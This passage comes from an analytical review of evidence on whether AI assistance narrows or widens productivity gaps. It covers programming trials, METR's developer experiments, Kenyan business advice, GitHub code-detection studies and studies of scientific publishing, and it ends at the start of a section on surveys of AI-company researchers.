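Some people did learn with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or fix their code and averaged about 33%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or concepts, sometimes along with code, and averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The four who delegated everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, while the seven who asked only about concepts took 22. Participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. If the approach did cause the difference, learning the library took only a few extra minutes.

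The Argentine data contain a similar pattern. People who got a lot of help from AI did equally well on the main task whether they spent a long or a short time on it. On the follow-up questions, those who had spent longer scored 0.73 standard deviations above the less educated control group's average, while those who had spent less time scored only 0.07 above it. Again, nobody assigned people to spend more or less time on the task.

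Over several years, such habits could affect who becomes an expert. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The study linked their records from a practice site, where anyone can use AI, to two supervised contests that ban it. The results are consistent with the contests selecting people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. Two programmers can therefore produce the same work with AI while one learns much less than the other. Employers may not notice the difference, because usage data record what people do with AI, not what they could do without it (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026).

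So a tool can narrow the gap in today's output and still slow the progress of the people who have most to learn. This may not matter much to a company that expects AI to keep improving and always be available. It matters more if the company needs people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

### How closely the tasks resemble research

Most of the tasks in these experiments were short. A chat lasted about 40 minutes at the software company and 8 minutes at Alibaba, and the Argentine task took around 10 minutes. Participants worked on problems someone else had chosen and rarely had to decide whether a question was worth answering. A good answer was already known or easy to recognise.

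Parts of AI research resemble the tasks in these experiments, such as writing a script to clean data, finding out why a test fails or learning a new library. AI could well help weaker researchers catch up on such work. But Shockley's model of eight abilities implies that this would do little to equalise their total output if the rest of the job stayed the same.

Copying also requires an existing solution to copy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen but which appeared often enough in its training data. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion. Many research problems have no past solution. Newer AI models can solve some of these, but a model that can do so may also be better than the strongest researchers at that task, which would leave less reason to expect the weakest to gain most.

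The software experiments come closest to research engineering, because developers did their ordinary work over a long period. But the researchers measured output mainly by counting pull requests and similar units, so a minor fix could count as much as a change that improved the whole product. If AI helped junior developers finish more minor fixes and senior developers make better design decisions, the count would miss most of the benefit to senior developers.

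## Experiments in which stronger performers gained most or experts gained little

AI assistance doesn't always favour the weaker performer. In a field experiment in Kenya, AI advice made struggling business owners worse off and may have made successful ones better off, which widened the gap between them. Experiments with expert programmers found that AI saved them little time or slowed them down. Unlike the Kenyan result, this would narrow the gap between experts and beginners if beginners gained a lot.

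### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, restaurants and internet cafés, for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. A randomly chosen half could ask any question of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 over WhatsApp. The other half got a standard business guide, which only one owner later mentioned when describing changes they had made. The team's article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the trial ran from May to November 2023 and that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

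Otis and colleagues combined each owner's revenue and profit into one measure of performance, and split the owners at the median of their performance before the trial. Across all owners, the adviser had no detectable effect. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), low performers did nearly 10% worse with it and high performers may have done over 15% better. At roughly those rates, a weak business making 10,000 shillings a month would drop to 9,000 and a strong one making 30,000 would rise to 34,500, so the strong business would make 3.8 times as much as the weak one instead of 3 times.

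The loss for low performers is better established than the gain for high performers. In the 2024 version, the 95% interval for low performers ran from a loss of 0.15 standard deviations to a loss of 0.03. For high performers it ran from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.38, so the true effect could be zero. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because Otis and colleagues divided the control group in the same way.

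High and low performers asked the adviser about the same topics, sent similar numbers of messages and received about 24 suggestions each on average. Classifiers given either their questions or the adviser's answers did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

The owners differed in which suggestions they acted on. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 39% of low performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with it. High performers made more specific changes. One internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

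Advice to offer discounts can be good for one owner and bad for another. Suppose two shops sell the same number of items at 100 shillings each, but an item costs one shop 80 shillings and the other 40. If both cut prices by 10%, the shop with the higher costs has to sell twice as many items to make the same profit, while the other has to sell only 20% more. An owner who knows the shop's margins can work this out, but the adviser had only the information owners gave it.

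Bad choices about discounts and advertising probably explain only part of the loss. If the additional 12% of low performers who mentioned them accounted for the whole loss, each would have had to lose at least two thirds of their revenue and profit. The owners may have made other unhelpful changes, or left some discounts out of their descriptions. Otis and colleagues also ranked owners by revenue and profit instead of measuring judgement directly, so the high performers had bigger businesses, and may have had more money to carry out a good idea as well as more skill at recognising one.

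Even so, the result is a problem for models such as Ide and Talamàs's, in which AI advice helps the least knowledgeable because it never misleads them. The Kenyan owners had to pick a few suggestions from a long list, and some would have hurt their businesses.

Dang and Nguyen argue in *Verified, not generated* (2026) that AI widens gaps when users have to check its output themselves, because checking takes knowledge that weaker users lack. They point out that the consultants who gained from GPT-4 on suitable tasks were less likely to get the right answer when they used it on a task beyond its abilities. In their own study, a tutor checked AI-made study materials before a university class received them, and about three quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of exam results. But no class received unchecked materials, so the study can't show that the checking caused this pattern.

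A researcher who asks an AI for ten possible experiments is in much the same position as the Kenyan owners. Most research ideas fail, and testing a plausible one can take weeks of computing time. An AI better than 2023's GPT-4 would make fewer bad suggestions, and might begin with questions about the laboratory's circumstances.

### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, the most direct evidence that AI widens gaps among scientists was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that MIT has since disavowed. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, released it in November 2024. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 materials scientists, in random order, an AI tool that proposed new materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

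According to the paper, the top scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little. Toner-Rodgers argued that this was because top scientists could recognise the AI's promising suggestions, while others wasted time testing poor ones.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists, had praised the paper but later came to doubt it. They took their concerns to the university, which reviewed the paper confidentially. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details of the review's findings, citing student privacy. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke publicly because the paper was already influencing discussions and projections of AI's effect on science.

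People had cited the paper as evidence that AI was already speeding up discovery in industrial laboratories, and that it favoured the best scientists by making judgement the scarce skill in research. Either claim could still be true, since a discredited study isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. But the paper was the only apparent measurement from a working laboratory that supported the claim about judgement. That claim now depends mainly on economic theory and on experiments with people who aren't scientists, such as the Kenyan owners.

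### Skill with AI as a separate ability

So far, "stronger performer" has meant someone who does well without AI. The people who do best with AI may be partly different people.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except language models. On a test afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

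Students' skill at getting useful answers out of an AI and checking them predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but their grades and their scores on an earlier test did not. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill. Beginners without it gained much less.

If the same is true in AI laboratories, some of today's best researchers could lose their lead to colleagues who are better at directing AI. Suppose one researcher produces 12 units a year and another produces 4. If AI raises the first researcher's output by 20% and triples the second's, they produce 14.4 and 12. An observer might conclude that AI helped the second researcher catch up by supplying missing knowledge, when the actual reason was much greater skill at using AI.

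The evidence for a separate skill is fairly weak, though. The paper lists skill with AI among the things students rated themselves on in a survey, but later describes it as inferred from their behaviour. If students rated themselves, the ratings may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm.

Skill with AI also had a correlation of 0.46 with measured knowledge. If both followed bell curves, about 65% of students in the top half for knowledge would also be in the top half for skill, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

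Another weakness is that twenty students withdrew from the group without language models and nine from the group with ChatGPT. Anand and Idan interpret this as a sign that students thought studying without AI was less worthwhile, but the withdrawals also mean that those who took the final test were no longer a random sample. The study detected no effect of grades or prior knowledge, but with so few students it could have missed a moderate one.

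Some of the inequality may be easy to reduce. Beginners given ChatGPT and a list of topics in a sensible order scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for those given ChatGPT alone. Their scores were also closer together, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The list seemed to help students with little AI skill the most, though these differences could be due to chance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

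Other studies of students differ on who gains. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two small studies that suggest stronger students benefit more. In its own records of 138,386 students, the effect of ChatGPT's release on grades didn't detectably differ between students with strong and weak academic backgrounds. But instructors had been moving away from take-home work, which may have hidden some of AI's effect.

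### Experts working on their own code

METR's first trial tested AI on programmers who needed little help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, split where possible into pieces of two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

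The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly worked with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and with versions of Claude that were among the best models at the time. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The forecast allows for some tasks being harder than others. The effect on time is exp(β) − 1, which came to 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, because slightly harder tasks happened to fall into the AI group.

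Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers knew which tasks suited AI, since they weren't slower with it on the tasks where they had predicted the biggest savings. But they wrongly believed that AI helped overall, which may have led them to use it on tasks they would have finished sooner without it.

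The slowdown was greater on tasks developers already knew how to do and smaller on those where they needed to look things up. Several said AI had helped them with unfamiliar tools. This fits the idea that AI helps most where a person lacks knowledge, even if that person is generally an expert. A star researcher who moves into a new area might gain a lot from AI for a few months and much less after that.

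Checking the AI's work also took time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three quarters said they read every line it wrote. In a sample of screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output and 4% waiting for it. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line was still needed to handle old data.

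The developers may simply have been bad at using AI, but the trial gives little support to the idea that experienced AI users were faster. At first, practice seemed to matter, because the only developer known to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported to Becker and colleagues having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. That developer was slower with AI, and the average effect for the two was roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the matter.

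The trial also does not show that AI helps weaker programmers more, because it included none. About three quarters of the 16 developers were slower with AI, but each developer's estimate rests on only about 15 tasks. The trial is best read as measuring what early-2025 tools did for experts on code they knew very well.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR's second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on a wider range of projects. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code. The table gives METR's estimates for both trials and converts them into the number of tasks a developer would finish per hour.

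| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval | Implied change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it, though both later intervals include zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but calls the trial's method "now unreliable".

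The main reason is the selection effect described earlier, in which keen users of AI stayed away from the study or withheld tasks. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

A few missing tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. Across all ten, it saves 32.5%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI saves 60%, the average saving on the remaining six is about 14%.

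METR had also made the problem worse by cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer might work on one task while an agent does another. If a developer runs three agents at once and each task takes an hour from start to finish, the time per task may show no gain, even though the developer finishes three tasks an hour instead of one. This would hide most of the benefit for people who are good at managing several agents.

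METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers. But developers may refuse to work without AI even if it doesn't make them much faster. Those in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Some of them said AI made work less tiring, which may be why people prefer to use it.

The refusals also make it harder to tell who gains most. The most eager AI users could be the best programmers or weaker ones who depend on AI to keep up, so the trial may be missing AI's effect near the top of the range or near the bottom.

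In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the data METR released, TFD (2026) looked for variation among the tasks and developers that remained. Overall, tasks took 6% less time with AI. They took 12% less time when developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% less otherwise. The developer who seemed to gain most took 25% less time with AI.

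These differences are smaller than some of the gains developers claimed. They are also uncertain, since TFD gave no intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. As a rough exercise, TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimated saving to 20%. Nobody can check that assumption, because METR has no times for tasks that developers never submitted. The analysis also doesn't show whether the developers who gained most were the stronger programmers.

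### A trial of experts, developers and non-coders

A much larger experiment could answer that question more directly. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day trial with 6,806 employees of an Indian technology-services company and expected about 5,000 to attend. The trial took place in August 2026, but its registry entry, dated 10 August, contains no results.

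The participants included 1,537 senior technical staff, 2,713 developers and 2,556 people in jobs such as sales who typically can't code. Each person was randomly assigned a weaker or stronger set of AI models, though senior technical staff and developers could also be assigned no AI. Hidden automatic tests scored everyone's work on the same 14 programming tasks. The company took away participants' usual AI tools without warning, and they learned whether they would have AI only when they logged in. That should largely prevent the kind of refusals that spoiled METR's later trial, although some people may still have stopped trying once they learned they had no AI.

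Bennett and colleagues measured participants' abilities before the trial, including coding knowledge, experience, skill with AI, reasoning and working memory. They predict that people who score higher on each measure will gain more from AI, and that the stronger models will increase this advantage. If they are right, AI will widen performance gaps even on assigned tasks, where most experiments have found that it narrows them. The trial could also show whether skill with AI matters separately from coding knowledge, as Anand and Idan's results suggest.

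Half of the tasks come as precise specifications, and half as transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague explains what they want. Both contain all the necessary information, but participants given a transcript have to work out what the program should do. Bennett and colleagues expect AI to help less with the transcript tasks. Comparing the two formats could show whether the gap between strong and weak programmers depends on how much interpretation a task needs.

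None of the people who can't code work without AI. The analysis assumes that they would have scored zero without it, so every point they earn will count as a gain from AI. If one of them scores 40% with AI and an expert improves from 60% to 90%, the non-coder will have gained more points, but the company may only be able to use the expert's work.

Bennett and colleagues also removed any task that the strongest AI model solved on its first attempt when given the written specification, so participants can't do well just by pasting in the assignment and accepting the first answer. Human skill can therefore matter more than it would in a random sample of the company's programming work, much of which AI may already be able to do alone.

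## Records of AI use by programmers and scientists

Most experiments assign people their tasks, but researchers can also study the code and papers that people produce when they choose their own work. These records cover far more people than any trial. In one large study of programmers, only experienced people gained from AI, whereas among computer scientists, junior scholars' paper counts rose most. Studies of both groups have to account for the possibility that AI users were already more productive. Many also have to infer who used AI, since few people disclose it.

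### Recognising AI-written code

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied Python projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source software. They collected about 31 million commits (saved sets of changes to a project's code) made by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and the end of 2024.

The researchers trained a classifier to detect AI-written code, using Python functions, which are blocks of code that each do one job. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Because the two sets did similar jobs, the classifier had to learn differences in style. Given one function of each kind, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

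A classifier with known error rates can give a good estimate for a group even if it often misjudges single functions. The preprint of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), gives the correction:

AI's share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 95% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 35% of a group's functions, AI wrote about (35 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 29%, of them. The study's estimate for American developers at the end of 2024 was also 29%.

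### Beginners used AI more, and experienced programmers gained more

The newest American developers used AI for 37% of their functions and the most experienced for 27%. Experience here means years since a person's first recorded activity on GitHub, so someone who wrote software for a bank for twenty years and joined GitHub last month would count as a beginner. The measure also doesn't capture ability.

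To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with themselves at different times:

log(N + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

N is the number of commits a developer made in a quarter. The developer effect controls for a person's constant traits, such as lasting skill, and the quarter effect controls for changes that affect everyone. Going from no AI to a 29% share was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. The rise was 6.2% for experienced developers, while Daniotti and colleagues found no statistically significant change for early-career developers. Only experienced developers tried more new combinations of software libraries.

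This method accounts for the most obvious selection effect, that prolific programmers may be keener on AI, but not for temporary changes. A developer who starts an exciting project may write more code and also use AI more often, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the extra commits. Daniotti and colleagues ran a placebo test on the years before AI coding tools, when any code the classifier flagged as AI-written was a false alarm. The false alarms didn't predict output, so busy programmers don't simply write code that looks like AI's, but the test can't show whether people use AI more when they are busy.

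Errors in measuring AI use bias the estimates in the opposite direction. The preprint estimated a developer's AI share from eight functions at a time. If the true share is 30%, an estimate from eight functions will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, even with a perfect classifier. This noise makes any real effect look smaller, and it could shrink the estimate more for beginners if they write fewer functions. I would therefore treat the result for beginners as a failure to find a gain rather than as evidence that there was none.

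Beginners may also have saved time, which commits don't record. If AI wrote 37% of their functions and their output didn't change, they wrote about 37% fewer functions themselves. They might have spent that time on studying, on private projects or on nothing in particular.

In their preprint, Daniotti and colleagues noted that heavier use by beginners would, other things equal, narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers. In the published version, they estimated the effect of AI use separately by experience and warned that AI may widen the gap. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign of who benefits. They suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes, which fits the theory that gains depend on skill at checking, though they didn't measure that skill.

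### Coding agents

Most AI tools in use before 2025 completed lines of code or answered questions. The coding agents that followed are often easier to detect because they leave traces. Projects that use Claude Code often contain a file called CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex labels the branches of code it creates. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4%.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers by combining these traces with Microsoft's records of who used its GitHub Copilot tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adopting agents that work alongside the programmer, developers made 109% more commits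 on average. The table groups developers by how active they were before adoption, and its last column multiplies the first two figures to estimate roughly how many extra commits they made.

| Developers, by earlier activity | Commits per week before | Increase | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
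| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

Agents narrowed the gap between more and less active developers in percentage terms, but the most active quarter of developers still made more than two thirds of the extra commits. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Demirer and colleagues sorted each matched pair by the average of the two developers' earlier activity.

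People may adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy. To see how much this timing matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Adopters of both had a burst of activity that soon faded. The subscription had no lasting effect, but activity stayed about 23% higher after adopting Docker. Even if the whole Docker effect were due to timing, most of the 109% would remain.

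These results seem to contradict those of Daniotti and colleagues, and better tools can't be the whole explanation. Copilot's 2022 version, which only completed code, raised commits by 85% in the least active quarter of developers and 21% in the most active. But the least active quarter may include experienced engineers who work mostly on private company projects and rarely contribute to public ones. Sorting the same developers by both activity and experience would show whether it does.

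Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, found signs that experienced programmers are better at using agents. According to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, teams at companies that used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent. Each standard deviation of experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code, and experienced developers more often had a plan written before any code. LeadDev quotes Sarkar's suggestion that agents may shift programming from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents". The higher acceptance rate may mean that experienced programmers give agents clearer instructions, but they may also pick easier tasks for them or be less strict about what they accept.

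Practice with agents seems to matter less than the quality of the model. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These early adopters' gains shrank and then levelled off over the following months, and rose sharply only after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a later study in which Sarkar worked with Cursor on data from 500 companies. After the release of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, developers sent agents 44% more messages a week, and the increase was concentrated in more complex tasks. If stronger programmers are better at directing complex work, better models could shift the gains towards them.

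### From code to finished software

Commits are an early stage of production, and the gains shrink at each later stage. With agents that work alongside the programmer, Demirer and colleagues found 741% more lines of code, 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests and only 20% more releases (versions published for people to use). They attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

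They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose a stage of production combines code A and human review H with equal weights:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once the code has doubled, doubling the review as well would bring output to 2, while a further tenfold increase in code would bring it only to 1.26. When code is already plentiful, someone who can review twice as much therefore adds more to output than someone who can generate ten times as much code. The gap between programmers may thus depend increasingly on reviewing and on deciding what to build.

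The extra software may not be very useful either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. This could be partly because people take time to discover new software.

*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), development sped up in the first two months, while the code's complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checks rose over time. Programmers who merge more changes with AI may therefore leave their colleagues more code to repair later.

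### Scientists who used machine learning

The largest study of AI use by scientists covers much more than chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI as a research method from their titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. The most common methods were older kinds of machine learning, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Large language models appear only at the end of the period, and Hao and colleagues call their analysis of those years preliminary.

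Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, and the others took 8.7. But AI papers had smaller teams, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists, an average of 2.0 per paper instead of 2.9. AI may therefore have helped the juniors who used it while reducing the number of places for others.

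A threefold gap in output between AI users and other scientists could arise without AI helping anyone, because people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. Suppose 900 scientists write one paper each and 100 write ten each, every paper has a 1% chance of using AI, and AI has no effect on output. If anyone with at least one such paper counts as an AI user, there will be about 19 users, roughly half of them from the prolific group. The users will average 5.6 papers and everyone else 1.8, a ratio of 3.1.

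Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers had been similar, and the AI users still published more and received more citations. They conclude that AI itself contributes to the difference. The comparison makes early achievement a less likely explanation, but careers also diverge later for other reasons. For example, a large grant can pay for a machine-learning specialist and for five more papers unrelated to machine learning.

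### The narrowing of topics

More papers don't necessarily mean proportionally more progress, especially if they crowd into the same areas. To measure this crowding, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely batches of AI papers and batches of other papers spread through that space. The spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI batches. Most of the difference seems to come from the availability of data, since scientists use AI most in areas that already have a lot of data. Scientists also engaged with each other's work 22% less in research that followed AI papers.

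The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Papers that share a method may also have more similar abstracts, even when they address different questions. Still, the result suggests that what is good for a scientist can differ from what is good for a field. If ten laboratories use AI to publish on the same well-known protein database, all ten may gain citations while the field learns little more than it would have from three of them.

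Chatbots could also narrow research by suggesting similar ideas and phrasing to everyone. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked for such convergence in about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, and concluded overall that the models had not yet transformed science. The next study even found some evidence that language models broaden what scientists read.

### Papers written with language models

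In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They then looked for the same shift in vocabulary in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first manuscript that passed a threshold.

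After adopting AI, authors posted more papers than similar authors who hadn't. The increase was 36% on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 53% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, with increases of 43% to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The highest figure for each group was on SSRN. At those rates, an author in the first group who had been writing 7 papers for every 10 by an author in the second would write about 9 for every 10 after both adopted AI. Names are a crude guide to anyone's first language, but the pattern is what we would expect if AI mainly made it easier to write in English.

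Because the comparison tracks changes in each author's own rate, it accounts for the possibility that adopters were always more prolific. The timing of adoption is harder to account for, because authors by definition adopt in a month when they submit something, and someone with three papers nearly ready is more likely to have one flagged soon. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may depend on productivity in this way, and that the study doesn't establish causation. The method also misses people who heavily edit AI's text, and it can't identify which co-author used AI. The study excludes the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research isn't mistaken for an effect of AI tools.

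Kusumegi and colleagues found some reason to doubt that the additional papers add equally to knowledge. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. A busy reviewer can no longer learn much about the research from polished prose, though the reversal doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. They worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations, which would help established scientists and could undo some of the benefit to newcomers.

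Adopters began citing slightly more varied work. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer on average and no more famous. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, since a scientist can read more widely while still studying the topics with the most data.

### Junior scholars and native speakers

Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, followed 4,582 computer scientists at 194 leading American universities, who wrote 218,723 papers between 2019 and 2024. They found that publication rates rose by about 8% after language models arrived, with rises of 3.2% in 2023 and 12.8% in 2024. They also found that the gain fell by roughly 1% with each additional year of experience. If that means one percentage point, the gains of two scholars ten years apart in experience would differ by more than the average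 gain.

Measuring a change across a whole group after language models arrived doesn't require detecting who used them, so it matters less if productive people tended to adopt them first. But anything else that changed after 2022 could account for part of the 8%. AI research attracted much more money and attention in those years, and many junior computer scientists work on AI. Kwon and Yang used two methods to construct a comparison, including a synthetic control, which combines unaffected groups to estimate how the affected one would otherwise have developed. However, it is hard to find researchers who were equally affected by the AI boom but not affected at all by language models.

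Native English speakers also pulled ahead of non-native speakers, the reverse of what Kusumegi and colleagues found. Differences between the samples may explain this. A non-native speaker with a post at a leading American university usually writes English well already and so has less to gain from an AI editor than a scientist in Seoul or São Paulo who has always paid for editing. Kusumegi and colleagues also measured gains only among detected adopters, whereas Kwon and Yang's groups include people who didn't use AI. If native speakers adopted AI at a higher rate, they could pull ahead as a group even if each adopter gained less.

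Other evidence on scientists fits better with AI narrowing the productivity gap. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that AI-assisted writing was growing fastest among non-English-speaking and less established scientists. *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (ProMarket, 2026), which describes its writers' own study of social and behavioural scientists, reports that AI users published substantially more with no loss of quality, and that the gain was especially clear among early-career scholars and those outside English-speaking countries.

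### Why junior scientists gained and junior programmers didn't

"Junior" means very different things in these studies. A junior computer scientist at a leading university has years of training and can probably tell whether a paragraph describes an experiment correctly. A junior GitHub user may have been programming for six months. Both results would make sense if AI helps people who know enough to check its work and are slow at the part it does for them. The junior scholar meets both conditions, but the beginning programmer is slow without knowing enough to check the AI's work.

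Writing papers also differs from writing code. An author who uses AI to draft a paper's introduction already has the results, and a clumsy sentence does little harm. But a function written by AI has to work with the rest of the program, and a beginner may spend hours finding out why it doesn't. Faster writing also quickly raises the paper count of anyone with unpublished results, because a paper is finished once it has been written up.

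Senior scientists may gain less because they already had help. A professor whose students write the first drafts saves little time by using a chatbot to write them, and is already credited as an author on those papers. Senior programmers more often write code themselves, and AI may free them to do more of it. Daniotti and colleagues cite a study in which access to Copilot let senior open-source developers spend less time on coordination and more on coding.

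Usage data can also differ from experimental results because people choose whether to use AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas argues that an experiment may find the largest gains among less skilled people while economy-wide data show larger gains among the more skilled, because skilled people are more likely to adopt AI. That can't explain the result for programmers, since beginners used AI more. It may fit scientists better as they move from chatbots that edit prose to agents that run analyses. In a survey of social scientists, Anthropic found that coding agent use varied more by career stage, sex and type of university than general AI use did, and was notably higher at private and high-status universities.

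## Surveys and internal data from AI companies

Researchers at AI companies do most of their work in private, so public records like GitHub's cover little of it. The best-known figure for these researchers is the roughly fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026. Outsiders' estimates for that spring are lower, at about 1.5 to 2.5 times. All these figures depend on surveys or on internal records that Anthropic has published only in summary, and none of the summaries separates the strongest researchers from the rest.

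### METR's survey of technical workers

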